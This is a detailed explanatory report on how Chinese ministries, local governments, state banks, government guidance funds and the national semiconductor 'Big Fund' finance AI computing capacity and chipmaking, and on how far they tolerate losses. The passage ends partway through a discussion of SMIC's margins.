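# How the Chinese state and local governments finance AI compute, and how far they tolerate losses

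## Who pays for AI computing capacity in China

Artificial intelligence runs on compute, the processing capacity that specialised chips in data centres supply. Developers use it to train models and then to answer users' requests. In China, private technology companies pay for much of this capacity, and the state pays for a good part of the rest. The state's share comes from ministries in Beijing, provinces, cities, counties, state-owned companies and state banks. These bodies have separate budgets, and some can absorb much larger losses than others.

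### The layers of the state

Central ministries mostly plan. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which oversees the telecoms industry, and five other central bodies jointly issued the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, which set national targets for 2023 to 2025. The other five included the central bank and the commission that supervises the largest state-owned companies, so the plan had the backing of institutions that influence lending and corporate investment.

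Beijing also raises money directly, and its main instrument for large projects is the ultra-long special treasury bond, central-government debt that usually runs for more than ten years and pays for designated national purposes. According to Xinhua's *China raises 1.3 trillion yuan via ultra-long special treasury bonds* (2026), that year's 1.3 trillion yuan (about $193 billion) was divided three ways: 800 billion for "major national strategies" and security in key areas, 450 billion for consumer trade-ins and equipment upgrades, and 50 billion for a fund to boost domestic demand. None of this money is set aside specifically for computing, but data-centre projects can compete for funding from the 800 billion.

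Three policy banks, state lenders that carry out government aims, are another source of funding. Xinhua's *China channels 500 bln yuan through new policy-based financial instrument* (2025) reported that they put 500 billion yuan into projects through a new financing instrument in October 2025: 250 billion from the China Development Bank, 150 billion from the Agricultural Development Bank and 100 billion from the Export-Import Bank. According to China Daily, more than 40% of the Export-Import Bank's share went to over 150 projects in the digital economy and AI. That is more than 40 billion yuan, though "digital economy" covers much besides data centres.

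In *From growth engine to fiscal drag*, the public-finance scholar Christine Wong writes that China's local governments finance some 80% of the country's infrastructure and account for about 85% of budget spending, but collect only about 55% of revenue. Transfers from Beijing fill the gap in their day-to-day budgets, and since 2022 those transfers have used up all of the central government's own revenue.

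AI computing centres have appeared at every one of these levels. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), a survey by a research institute under MIIT, describes a city centre in Wuhan that opened in 2021 and a small one serving the county-level city of Lichuan. It also describes a China Mobile site in Harbin with about seventeen times the capacity of the Wuhan centre. China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom are the three state-owned telecom carriers, and they invest on their own balance sheets.

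A single investment can involve several of these layers. WireScreen (2026), a firm that traces corporate ownership, examined the Beijing company of Moonshot, which develops the Kimi AI models. It found that eighteen government bodies indirectly held 18.1% of the shares, from the national pension fund (7.4%) down to a district asset office (0.1%). None was a direct shareholder, and WireScreen identified them by tracing funds and partnerships back to their investors.

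### Why local governments borrow through companies and projects

Local governments in China began borrowing through companies after a 1994 tax reform moved a large share of revenue to the central government but left spending duties where they were. Local governments could not legally issue bonds or take bank loans to cover the shortfall, but they could own companies that borrowed. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *The ABCs of LGFVs* (2024) describes how this led to the local government financing vehicle, a company that a local government owns and that borrows and builds on its behalf. The central government knew about the arrangement, which the political scientist Jean Oi and two co-authors call a "grand bargain" in a study covered by Stanford APARC's *Bargaining Behind Closed Doors*. Under this bargain, localities went along with fiscal recentralisation and were free to raise money indirectly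 in return.

After a 2013 audit showed how much debt had piled up, the central government tried to replace borrowing through financing vehicles with bonds issued by local governments themselves. From 2015 it allowed these bonds within annual quotas and barred the vehicles from borrowing on local governments' behalf. One permitted type is the special-purpose bond, which finances a named project, such as a toll road, and is meant to be repaid from that project's income. A computing centre meets this condition only if customers rent its chips.

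The bond quotas always fell far short of what local governments spent on infrastructure. In 2021, according to Wong, they invested about 12.2 trillion yuan against quotas of about 4.5 trillion. Land sales were supposed to cover much of the difference, but revenue from them peaked that year at 8.7 trillion yuan and then collapsed with the property market. Local financing vehicles borrowed more to make up the shortfall. The International Monetary Fund estimates that their debt rose from 40 trillion yuan in 2019 to 66 trillion in 2024.

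One project often draws on several of these sources. In an example from the China-analysis site Echowall, the central budget pays for a high-speed railway line and local special bonds pay for a city's station. Financing vehicles develop urban land and invest in commercial projects such as industrial parks.

By late 2026 old debts were a major concern for local governments. They had sold almost 10.4 trillion yuan of bonds by the end of November, more than in all of 2025, but Yicai Global's *China's Local Gov't Bond Sales Top Last Year's Total* (2026) ties the rise to efforts to ease existing debt burdens. *Beijing Lets Local Governments Tap 550 Billion Yuan in Unused Debt Quotas* (Cheng, 2026) reports that in October the finance ministry let localities use another 550 billion yuan of unused debt quota, with 300 billion for county and district budgets and 250 billion for infrastructure.

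### What a data centre costs

A data centre houses servers in racks and supplies them with large amounts of power and cooling. Chinese officials use the term "intelligent computing centre" (智算中心) for a data centre built around AI accelerators, chips that perform huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. A fast internal network connects the chips so that thousands can work on one task. CAICT estimates that training the largest models takes a cluster of at least 10,000 high-end accelerators, while adapting a smaller model to one industry takes perhaps a tenth of that capacity.

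Chips are by far the largest cost of building and running an AI data center. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimated the cost of building a 400-megawatt site in China and running it for three years. Cooling and ordinary servers use some of the power, leaving about 312 megawatts for AI hardware, enough for 520 of Huawei's CloudMatrix384 systems at roughly $8 million each. The table compares this case with one in which the operator buys Nvidia's H200 chips.

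| Cost over three years | With Huawei systems | With Nvidia H200s |
|---|---|---|
| AI hardware | $4.16 billion (60%) | $13.8 billion (83%) |
| Construction | $2.4 billion (35%) | $2.4 billion (14%) |
| Electricity | $350 million (5%) | $350 million (2%) |
| Staff | $33 million (0.5%) | $33 million (0.2%) |

These rough estimates assume power at about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, chips that are busy 60% of the time, and hardware that the owner replaces after three years. If the same Huawei systems ran for six years, electricity would still be just under a tenth of the total cost. The estimates leave out the network between racks, and including it would lower electricity's share.

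Chinese planners have often used a very different figure. The National Development and Reform Commission, the top economic planning body, justified moving data centres to the energy-rich west by saying that electricity can make up 70% of operating costs. As Irene and Nick point out in *"Eastern Data, Western Compute" is Fake*, the two figures can both be right, because operating costs exclude the building and the chips. For a public investor, the count that includes them matters more. On the Huawei figures, about 95% of the money is spent before the first customer arrives, and cheap power can do little to recover it.

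### How China counts capacity and use

Officials report national computing capacity in EFLOPS, or quintillions (billion billions) of calculations per second. The total depends on the precision of each calculation, since chips work faster on shorter numbers. CAICT counts at 16-bit precision, which is common in AI training, and put the national total at 788 EFLOPS in June 2025. A year later the official total was 2,185 EFLOPS, up 177%, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). The increase from CAICT's 788 to 2,185 is also 177%, so the two totals were very probably measured the same way.

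EFLOPS figures measure what installed chips could do at full speed, not whether anyone is using them. Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, told a conference in November 2026 that operators should track three rates, according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026). The rack-up rate (上架率) is the share of a centre's racks that have servers installed. The allocation rate is the share of installed capacity assigned to customers. Effective utilisation is the share of installed capacity doing productive work.

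The three rates can differ widely. Suppose a hypothetical centre has room for 1,000 racks and its operator fills 700, a rack-up rate of 70%. Customers sign up for 500 of the 700, an allocation rate of 71%. If those customers keep their chips busy 60% of the time, effective utilisation is 43%, and the site is running at 30% of its designed capacity.

Even a busy chip runs below its rated speed, because it spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or other chips. According to CAICT, reaching 40–50% of theoretical speed during training is rather good for a cluster.

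The most quoted official statistic, 71.4% for June 2026, measures how full the racks are in computing facilities of all kinds. CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots* (2026) calls it the "overall rack utilization rate". Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) omits the word "rack" and calls it the "overall utilization rate" of computing facilities. A reader would naturally take this to mean that China's AI chips are busy 71% of the time, which the figure does not measure.

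### How much there is, and who owns it

China's officially reported AI computing capacity has grown very fast. The National Data Administration counted 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, according to figures in Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). Six months later, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) reported a total of 2,185 EFLOPS. MIIT is targeting 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030. Its plan also includes a projected 3.8 trillion yuan of investment in information infrastructure, not limited to AI, between 2026 and 2030, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026).

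Outside analysts more often measure data centres by electrical capacity. The research firm SemiAnalysis mapped more than 1,000 Chinese facilities individually and put the total at over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States by the end of 2026. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) says that earlier published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15 because the biggest tenant publishes no accounts, several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange, and most of the primary sources are in Chinese.

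Figures in gigawatts overstate China's position in AI computing because they include ordinary data centres and ignore chip quality. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counted chips instead, and estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI computing power at the end of 2025. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70%. Epoch AI excluded smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad, so the share they can use is higher.

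China's official total of 1,590 EFLOPS can be roughly compared with Epoch AI's by converting it to Nvidia H100s, the usual unit in such comparisons. An H100 is rated at about a thousandth of an EFLOPS at 16-bit precision, so the official total equals about 1.6 million H100s on paper. Epoch AI's percentages imply about one million. Epoch AI did not count smuggled chips or chips from smaller Chinese makers, which may explain part of the difference. The two totals are still much closer to each other than the estimates in gigawatts are.

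The state telecom carriers held most of the market in the 2010s and still own a third of national data-centre capacity, according to Everlyn and colleagues. ByteDance, the private company behind TikTok and the Doubao chatbot, occupies about a fifth of national capacity and rents nearly all of it. The two shares can overlap, because ByteDance can be a tenant in a building that a carrier owns.

The property figures also refer to buildings, which cost less than the servers inside them. In a large lease of this kind, the landlord usually provides the building, power and cooling, and the tenant brings the servers. A carrier can therefore own a third of the capacity but have bought far less than a third of the chips, and private companies pay for a larger share of AI hardware than the property figures suggest. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu alone spent $20 billion on capital investment in the second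 quarter of 2026. The public sector bears more of the risk when a city or state company also buys the chips and then has to look for users.

### Three meanings of "tolerating losses"

The claim that the Chinese state tolerates losses on AI can mean three different things. The state may invest at an expected return below what a private investor would demand. It may keep paying for a project that has started to lose money. Or someone in the financing chain may avoid recording the loss. A government can do any one of these without the others. For instance, a fund might knowingly accept a poor return to support domestic chip-making, but still close failed projects promptly and publish the results.

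Financing vehicles show all three, though the evidence covers their whole business, which is mostly roads, utilities and housing. The Reserve Bank of Australia cites a return on assets of 1.2% for the vehicles, against borrowing costs of around 5% in 2023. Lenders charge them less interest than the risk would justify because they expect the local government to support them.

Local governments have so far proved those lenders right. About half of the vehicles had interest bills larger than their operating income in 2022, yet none had made a major default on a public bond by the time the Reserve Bank published its article in October 2024. Economists say an organisation has a soft budget constraint when it expects to be rescued if it loses money, and behaves accordingly. Beijing has sometimes strengthened that expectation, as when it guaranteed all the vehicles' maturing debt through 2025. But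 it has not forgiven the debt. Wong quotes the official maxim that "each family must carry its own child", and the relief Beijing offers is cheaper bonds that localities must still repay.

Losses stay off the books mainly because banks often extend the loan or lower the interest rate when a financing vehicle cannot repay. If a bank refused, it would have to classify the loan as bad and set money aside against it, which many small local banks lack the capital to do. Postponing repayment can be reasonable for a road, which will still carry traffic in ten years, but AI chips age much faster. ChinaTalk assumes that an owner will want to replace them after about three years, so a bank that keeps extending a loan for a computing centre may still be recording it at full value when hardly anyone wants to rent the equipment.

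## Government guidance funds: how public money becomes equity in AI firms

Chinese governments buy shares in AI companies mainly through government guidance funds (政府引导基金), which invest public money and try to attract other investors to industries the government has chosen. Unlike a bank that lends to a computing centre, a fund that buys shares normally cannot demand repayment on a fixed date, and recovers its money only if the company pays dividends or someone later buys the shares.

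The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) introduced the term "government guidance fund" in 2005. Unlike the financing vehicles behind China's infrastructure boom, a guidance fund can back private companies and hire private venture capitalists to choose them (Wei, Ang and Jia, 2023, *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China*). Local governments set up funds fastest in the mid-2010s, after the State Council, China's cabinet, restricted the tax breaks and cheap land they had been using to attract companies. More than 400 new funds appeared in 2016.

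Other investors have since pulled back. According to Wang's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, foreign investors took part in 54.8% of Chinese venture capital by deal value in 2018, but roughly 20% in 2023. The share of venture fundraising by funds that raise dollars fell from nearly 14% in 2021 to barely 1% by early 2025. In 2024, when fundraising sank to its lowest level in almost a decade, state-owned capital made up 82% of new contributions from funds' outside investors. A young AI company that raises venture capital in China will therefore often receive some public money, even if it deals only with private investors.

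### How much money the funds hold

By the end of 2024, China had 2,178 guidance funds with 7.7 trillion yuan (about $1.1 trillion) of committed capital, according to figures from the research firm Zero2IPO that Wang cites. Committed capital is money that investors have promised, which they usually pay in instalments as the fund's manager finds companies to invest in. If the manager finds few, much of the money is never paid.

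Governments also have reasons to delay their contributions. In January 2025 the General Office of the State Council (2025) told finance departments to time contributions to a fund's investment progress and cash balance, so that money does not sit idle. District rules can be stricter. Bao'an, a district of Shenzhen, pays into a fund only after other investors have paid 60% of the current instalment, according to its *宝安区产业投资引导基金2024年度拟参股市场化子基金申报指南* (2024).

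The 7.7 trillion yuan also includes public-private partnership funds, which invest in infrastructure. Investors had committed 6.44 trillion yuan to the other 2,023 funds, only 62% of the funds' combined target of 10.39 trillion. Even these figures can include the same money twice, because guidance funds invest in other guidance funds.

### Following one yuan to a company

The NDRC and the Ministry of Finance launched the national venture capital guidance fund on 26 December 2025. The fund has 100 billion yuan of central government money and a planned life of 20 years. Its predecessor started in 2007 with 1 billion yuan, according to China Policy's *launching a National Venture Capital Guidance Fund*.

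The money first goes to the company that manages the national fund. Its president, Huo Fupeng, also directs an innovation centre of the NDRC, the state planning commission, which keeps the commission close to top-level decisions. The company invests the money in three regional funds, which cover the area around Beijing, the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai, and the Greater Bay Area of Guangdong, Hong Kong and Macao. Local governments, state-owned companies, banks and private investors can also invest in these regional funds.

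The regional fund then buys a share of a sub-fund. In Xinhua's *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation* (2025), officials said that professional managers, chosen by competition, would raise money for the sub-funds, pick companies and later sell the stakes. The officials expected more than 600 sub-funds. At least 70% of the national fund's capital must go to seed and early-stage companies. Caixin's *China Launches $14 Billion State Fund to Back Strategic Tech Industries* (2025) adds that the fund favours companies valued below 500 million yuan and limits each investment to 50 million yuan.

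Some of the money goes directly into companies rather than through sub-funds. By March 2026 the Beijing-area fund had agreed to invest in four sub-funds and directly in one company, and had paid its first contribution, according to GMT8 Press' *Deepening the linkage of national-level funds, Tianjin landed the first batch* (2026).

The industry and finance ministries guided the creation of the National AI Industry Investment Fund in January 2025, days after Washington tightened its export controls on advanced chips. Guozhi Investment, a state-backed firm in Shanghai, manages the fund's 60 billion yuan. Cao reported in *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* that the fund would buy stakes across the AI supply chain, including in computing power, algorithms, data and applications. Part of its money came from the third phase of the Big Fund, the central government's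 semiconductor fund, so adding the two funds' totals would count some money twice.

Money from guidance funds usually passes through other funds before it reaches a company. Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, found that 73% of the money went first to intermediate funds. Many of those invested in further funds, and the economists had to trace shareholdings through four layers to connect more than 90% of the money to companies that make something.

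### How 100 billion yuan is supposed to become a trillion

The government wants the 100 billion yuan of central money to mobilise 1 trillion yuan, which can build up over the fund's 20 years. For comparison, all equity investment in China came to 638.1 billion yuan in 2024, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025).

The multiplication happens in two steps. For the first step, GMT8 Press' *The establishment of three sub-funds of the National Venture Capital Guidance Fund* (2025) uses company-register data to give the size of each regional fund on 22 December 2025.

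| Regional fund | Registered capital (billion yuan) |
|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | 29.6 |
| Yangtze River Delta | 47.1 |
| Greater Bay Area | 45.1 |
| Total | 121.8 |

If all the central money goes into these three funds, other investors have added about 22 billion yuan, bringing the total to 1.22 yuan for every central yuan. To get from 121.8 billion yuan to 1 trillion, the sub-funds would have to be 8.2 times as large as the regional funds' contributions to them. The regional funds would then hold about 12% of the average sub-fund, with outside investors supplying the other 88%. With 600 sub-funds, the average one would have about 1.7 billion yuan, including some 200 million from a regional fund.

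China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms* (2025) puts each regional fund at more than 50 billion yuan, which may be a fundraising target. At 50 billion each, the sub-funds would have to total 6.7 times the regional funds' capital to reach the trillion yuan that officials announced, with the regional funds supplying 15% of the money. Even if the regional funds reach that size, nearly all of the leverage has to come from the sub-funds, which had barely started raising money at the time of the announcement.

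The national plan's tenfold multiple means a government share of 10%, which is demanding by the standard of existing funds. Bao'an may supply up to 30% of a sub-fund that invests in companies, a multiple of at least 3.3. In Shenzhen's call for managers of a new-energy fund, the city, its districts and their state-owned companies may together provide up to 70%, and at that maximum the multiple is only 1.4. A private-equity executive told Wei and colleagues that coastal governments could mobilise up to 70% of a fund's target size, while some northern governments put in perhaps 10% and left managers to find the rest. Those northern funds had more trouble attracting good managers. The national plan therefore relies on terms that have worked badly in poorer provinces, though it is starting in three of the richest regions in China.

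The trillion would also include much less private money than the word "mobilise" suggests. Chinese officials call the outside contributions "social capital" (社会资本), a term that covers state-owned companies and state banks as well as private investors. The national audit office examined 235 guidance funds in 2016 and found that private capital made up 15% of what they had raised. At that rate, a trillion yuan would include 150 billion of private money. Most of the rest would come from other parts of the state, so the plan could reach its target mainly by redirecting public money already available for investment.

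### How a 20-year fund produces five-year demands

Officials describe guidance funds as "patient capital", meaning that the investors can wait many years for a technology to succeed. The national venture fund has a 20-year term, but the companies it invests in often have much less time to succeed, because each layer between them and the treasury adds its own conditions.

Panyu, a district of Guangzhou, publishes its full conditions for investing in sub-funds in its *番禺区战略性新兴产业创业投资引导基金2024年度申报指南* (2024). The district plans a guidance fund of 1 billion yuan that will last 20 years. Sub-funds it invests in should last no more than ten years. The district contributes at most 20% of a sub-fund and at most 50 million yuan, and it pays after the other investors, in proportion to what they have paid.

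In return, the manager must meet a local reinvestment requirement (返投). Within five years of receiving the district's money, the manager must invest at least 1.5 times that amount in Panyu. In a hypothetical sub-fund of 250 million yuan with the maximum district contribution of 50 million, the manager would have to invest at least 75 million in the district, or 30% of the fund, though the district supplied only 20%.

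A manager can comply more easily by backing companies elsewhere that then move to Panyu and do real business there. These investments count at one and a half times their value, so in the example, 50 million yuan would satisfy the entire requirement. This gives the manager a reason to choose companies that are willing to move, and gives other districts a reason to copy the rule.

A district has reason to set such terms, because its budget pays for the stake and without them the jobs and tax revenue could all go elsewhere. Beijing nevertheless regards the practice as wasteful. The State Council's 2025 guidance says that governments should not set up funds to attract investment, and it encourages them to lower or drop reinvestment ratios. National working measures issued that December on where funds may invest are also meant to prevent copycat competition. The new national fund does not require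 reinvestment in particular places, but a sub-fund that also accepts a district's money would still face that district's terms.

Local officials' career incentives further shorten the funds' investment horizon. According to Wang, these officials change posts every three to five years and want projects that show measurable progress before their next review. Wei and colleagues found that when a leader moves on, the successor often neglects the old fund and creates a new one to take credit for.

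Wei and colleagues' main example is Guizhou, a poor southwestern province with cheap power that tried to become the country's centre for big data. In 2016 its capital, Guiyang, and an insurance investment fund set up a Big Data Industry Fund, which they expected to attract 100–150 billion yuan. The province's leader, Chen Min'er, was transferred to Chongqing in July 2017. The researchers found no recorded investment by the fund as of 2021. Chen's departure was part of the problem, but Guizhou also had few local businesses that needed data services, and therefore few start-ups to invest in.

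Private managers add another deadline through the redemption clause, which obliges a company to buy back an investor's shares, with interest, if it misses an agreed target such as a date for listing on the stock exchange. Wang reports that more than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals contain one, and that in about two-thirds of cases the founder is personally liable too. These figures cover deals both with and without public money. *汉坤2025年度VC/PE项目数据分析报告* (2026), the law firm Han Kun's review of deals that closed in 2025, devotes eight pages to redemption rights, more than to any other contract term.

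A redemption clause turns shares into something close to a loan if the company misses an agreed target. Suppose an investor pays 50 million yuan for a stake, and the company must buy it back with 8% simple annual interest if it has not listed within five years. If it misses that deadline, the company owes 70 million yuan, and it has probably already spent the original 50 million on staff and rented chips. If several investors hold such clauses, the first to enforce them may take whatever cash remains. Guidance from the Supreme People's Court has given investors more reason to act quickly, because they must now exercise the right within six months of the missed target. According to Wang, investors have pursued founders' personal assets and put founders who cannot pay on a national blacklist of debtors.

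The time limits at each level look like this:

| Level | Time limit |
|---|---|
| National venture guidance fund | 20 years |
| Panyu district's guidance fund | 20 years |
| Sub-fund that takes Panyu's money | 10 years as a rule |
| Reinvestment in Panyu | 5 years after the district pays |
| Local official's time in a post | 3–5 years |
| Investor's decision to enforce a buyback | 6 months after the missed target |

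Wang concludes that companies often face a demand for returns within three to five years. Wang based this estimate partly on interviews with investors and employees in China, and nobody appears to have measured it across a large sample of deals. The written rules are consistent with it.

Public investors are more cautious than some officials suggest. At the launch of the national fund, a finance ministry official compared it to an "angel investor" that absorbs early risks. Panyu district shares losses in proportion to its stake if a sub-fund goes into liquidation, and its rules excuse the fund's management company for some losses on properly approved investments. But if a sub-fund misses its reinvestment target or makes no investments within a year, the district can demand its money back with interest from the manager. This gives managers good reason to demand similar guarantees from start-ups.

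### What studies of the funds have found

Wei and colleagues counted 1,849 guidance funds at the end of 2021, using Zero2IPO's records of publicly known investments. Of these, 480, or 26%, had finished raising money and reached their target size, while more than 61% were still raising money. Only 633, or 34%, had made at least one investment in a company or another fund.

Zero2IPO's estimate of the share of idle funds is probably too high, because it depends on public records, which miss quieter deals. An official audit published in 2018 found that 6 of 36 sampled funds, or 17%, had made no investments. That sample was small, but auditors could presumably see the accounts. The claim that funds raised far less than planned has better support, since an earlier Zero2IPO report put the gap at about 6 trillion yuan in 2019. Even wealthy cities had funds that did little. In 2021 Shenzhen closed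 19 inactive sub-funds and took back 5.72 billion yuan it had committed to them.

Wei and colleagues explain the shortfall partly through interviews with five people. Leading venture firms could raise money without accepting government conditions, so weaker firms were more likely to apply. Some local governments announced large funds but held back their own contributions, because a failed investment could bring accusations of losing state assets.

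To study what happened to AI companies that received government money, Beraja and colleagues combined Zero2IPO's data with a second investment database and with company registrations, which record shareholders even when nobody announces a deal. They found 1,863 government funds with $912 billion of capital by mid-2023. Between 2000 and 2023 these funds invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI companies.

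Both dollar figures have caveats. The $912 billion probably includes money that investors had promised but not yet paid, because it is close to the 6.44 trillion yuan of commitments in Wang's later figures. The definition of an AI company is also very broad. The economists searched official business descriptions for words such as "big data", "robotics" and "automation", and found 1.4 million matching firms.

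In a count of AI software products, firms with private investors had developed about three times as many before the investment as firms with government investors. After the investment, output at the government-backed firms grew by around 500% by the end of 2023, faster than at the privately backed firms, though the privately backed firms still produced more in total.

Government funds may therefore be good at finding promising companies that others overlook, but high percentage growth is also easier from a low starting point. A firm that goes from 2 products to 12 grows by 500%, while one that goes from 6 to 24 grows by 300% but adds almost twice as many products. Software counts also don't measure whether customers paid for the products or whether the funds made money. Beraja and colleagues present their results as descriptive and write that more evidence is needed to show that the innovation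 justified the spending.

Of the AI companies in the study, 4,115 had both government and private investors, and the government invested first in about 71% of these cases. Private investors were much more likely to follow when a government fund had chosen the company directly than when public money had reached it through another fund. The effect was strongest for companies that had produced little software. This suggests that private investors learn something from the government's choice, perhaps that the company will have political support.

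That result suggests a drawback in the design of the new national fund. The State Council encourages venture funds to invest through sub-funds because a long chain brings in other investors at every level and leaves the choice of companies to professionals. But a long chain also weakens the signal that seems to attract private investors to individual companies. How much this matters is unclear from the study, because government funds might pick different kinds of company when they invest directly.

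The evidence on local investing is also mixed. Companies with investors from their own region later produced more software than companies with investors from elsewhere, although the two groups had looked similar beforehand. Local knowledge seems to help, but the same advantage may not appear when a reinvestment rule forces an outside manager to invest in a district with few good companies.

Data on failures are much poorer. Wang cites roughly 80,000 Chinese AI companies that dissolved or deregistered over two years, a number that commentators use as evidence of a bubble. This number does not measure public losses. It is more than eight times the number of AI companies that Beraja and colleagues found with any government investment, so most of the 80,000 probably never had a guidance fund as a shareholder. If the count used a definition of "AI company" as broad as theirs, the 80,000 would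 be less than 6% of all AI firms.

### How much of the money reaches computing capacity

Cao lists computing power among the targets of the National AI Industry Investment Fund but gives no amounts. The official in charge singled out embodied AI, mostly robots, as an area where the fund planned to invest.

The AI fund's $8.2 billion is small compared with the cost of computing infrastructure. A 400-megawatt site needs about $4.16 billion of Huawei hardware, based on the ChinaTalk estimates in the previous section. The whole fund could therefore equip almost two sites, with nothing left for the buildings. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together invested more than twice the fund's size in one quarter of 2026.

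The national venture fund is even less suited to buying chips. Each investment is limited to 50 million yuan (about $7 million), while one Huawei CloudMatrix384 system costs roughly $8 million. The fund can help a company that designs a chip or writes software for data centres, but it cannot pay for a large cluster.

Robotics fits these limits better, and investors of all kinds have rushed into it. After the industry ministry published guidelines for humanoid robots in November 2023, provinces and cities drew up their own plans and set up dedicated funds. Chinese embodied AI start-ups raised about 50 billion yuan in 610 funding rounds in the first nine months of 2025, according to Wang. After the guidelines appeared, Unitree, a robot maker in Hangzhou, raised nearly 1 billion yuan from private investors such as Meituan and two state-backed ones, Shenzhen Capital Group and the China Internet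 Investment Fund. Its later backers included robotics and technology funds from Beijing and Shanghai.

Guidance funds also support computing capacity indirectly in two ways. They buy stakes in companies that make chips and chip-making equipment, a job done mainly by the Big Fund. They also own stakes in AI model developers such as Moonshot, whose indirect government shareholders WireScreen traced. Model developers can spend the money they raise on renting chips, so some of it ends up as income for data centres. The amount depends on the developers' budgets.

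Computing centres usually need other sources of finance for their buildings and servers. Tencent, Alibaba, Huawei and Apple all stored data in Guizhou while the local big-data fund had no recorded investments. Bao'an's 2024 list of industries for its sub-funds includes AI, semiconductors and robots, but not computing centres.

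## The national semiconductor fund: paying for chips before they are profitable

Guidance funds mostly buy small stakes in young companies, but a chip factory can cost tens of billions of yuan before it sells anything. The central government pays for such projects mainly through the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, which has raised money in three phases since 2014. AI data centres in China increasingly depend on the companies the fund supports, because American export controls restrict which AI chips and chip-making machines China can buy abroad.

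### Why a new chip factory loses money

A chip factory makes many chips at once on a disc of silicon called a wafer. The owner buys the machines before production starts, and accountants spread their cost over the years the machines are expected to last. This yearly charge, called depreciation, is the same whether the factory is running at full capacity or idle.

A new factory also has a low yield, meaning that few of the chips on each wafer work, and engineers can take years to raise it. CXMT, now China's largest maker of memory chips, initially aimed for a yield of at least 10% by the end of 2018, according to Yicai's *十年陪跑，万亿市值* (2026).

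Suppose a factory's machines cost 10 billion yuan and last five years, so depreciation is 2 billion a year. Staff, power and materials cost another 1 billion. Its wafers have room for 100 million chips a year, and a working chip sells for 50 yuan.

| Per year | At 10% yield | At 80% yield |
|---|---|---|
| Working chips | 10 million | 80 million |
| Sales | 0.5 billion yuan | 4 billion yuan |
| Costs, including depreciation | 3 billion yuan | 3 billion yuan |
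| Profit or loss | −2.5 billion yuan | +1 billion yuan |
| Cash left after running costs | −0.5 billion yuan | +3 billion yuan |

At 10% yield the factory reports a loss of 2.5 billion yuan but is only 0.5 billion short of cash, because the owner has already paid for the machines. If shareholders supplied the original 10 billion, they can keep the factory open by adding 0.5 billion a year.

If the owner instead borrowed the 10 billion at 5% interest, to be repaid over ten years, the first year's payments to the bank would raise the new cash the factory needs by 1.5 billion, to 2 billion. The bank could also force the factory into bankruptcy before the yield improved, which shareholders without a buyback clause could not do.

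Funding a factory by buying its shares gives it time to become profitable, but doesn't make it a good investment. If the price of a chip fell to 30 yuan, the factory would lose 600 million yuan a year even at 80% yield.

### The three phases of the Big Fund

The finance ministry and the state-owned China Development Bank supplied most of the money for the first phase. Asia Society's *China's Big Fund 3.0* describes this phase as a move from plain state support towards a more market-driven approach, in which the fund also raised money from state companies, financial institutions and private investors.

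The capital figures below come from Wang's ChinaTalk essay, and most of the holdings from TrendForce's *China's Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026).

| Phase | Capital | Main aim | Holdings include |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (2014) | 138.7 billion yuan | Build up the whole industry, especially factories | SMIC and Hua Hong (contract chipmakers), YMTC (storage chips), Naura (chip-making machines) |
| II (2019) | 204 billion yuan | Strengthen the supply chain against US restrictions, still with factories first | SMIC, YMTC, CXMT |
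| III (2024) | 344 billion yuan | Advanced packaging, equipment and materials, AI chips | Tuojing Jianke (chip-stacking machines), YunSilicon (networking chips), TsingMicro (AI chips) |

The three phases add up to 686.7 billion yuan, or nearly $100 billion. The third is about as large as the $52.7 billion that the US CHIPS and Science Act set aside for semiconductors, but as Wang points out, the two are hard to compare. The American programme gives grants and tax credits, whereas the Big Fund buys shares, so it can recover its money or make a profit if the companies succeed.

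The fund's third phase had 19 shareholders when it registered in May 2024. TechNode (2024) reported that the finance ministry held 17.44%, or about 60 billion yuan, and the China Development Bank's investment arm held 10.47%, or about 36 billion yuan. According to Fortune (2024), the others included state-owned banks and investment firms linked to local governments, so some of any loss will fall on banks and local governments.

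The fund's stakes are often large but rarely controlling. Its first two phases together own about 23% of YMTC, and the second phase owned 8.73% of CXMT before CXMT went public.

The third phase has mostly stopped funding factories that make older kinds of chip. Its deals so far look small for a fund of its size. In August 2026, TrendForce reported only two disclosed investments in packaging, which joins several chips into one unit. In one of them, the fund paid 300 million yuan for 31.58% of a chip-design business. It also paid 450 million yuan for its stake in Tuojing Jianke, a flagship deal in equipment. Together, these two stakes cost about 0.2% of the third phase's capital. Other deals may be larger or undisclosed, and some of the capital went to the National AI Industry Investment Fund.

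### SMIC's full factories and thin margins

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures chips that other companies design. Its accounts show how heavily expansion can strain a company's finances even when its factories are busy. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of making the goods.

| Quarter | Gross margin | Capacity in use |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2022 | 38.9% | 92.1% |
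| October–December 2025 | 19.2% | 95.7% |
| April–June 2026 | 25.3% | 93.7% |
| July–September 2026 | 29.9% | 97.3% |

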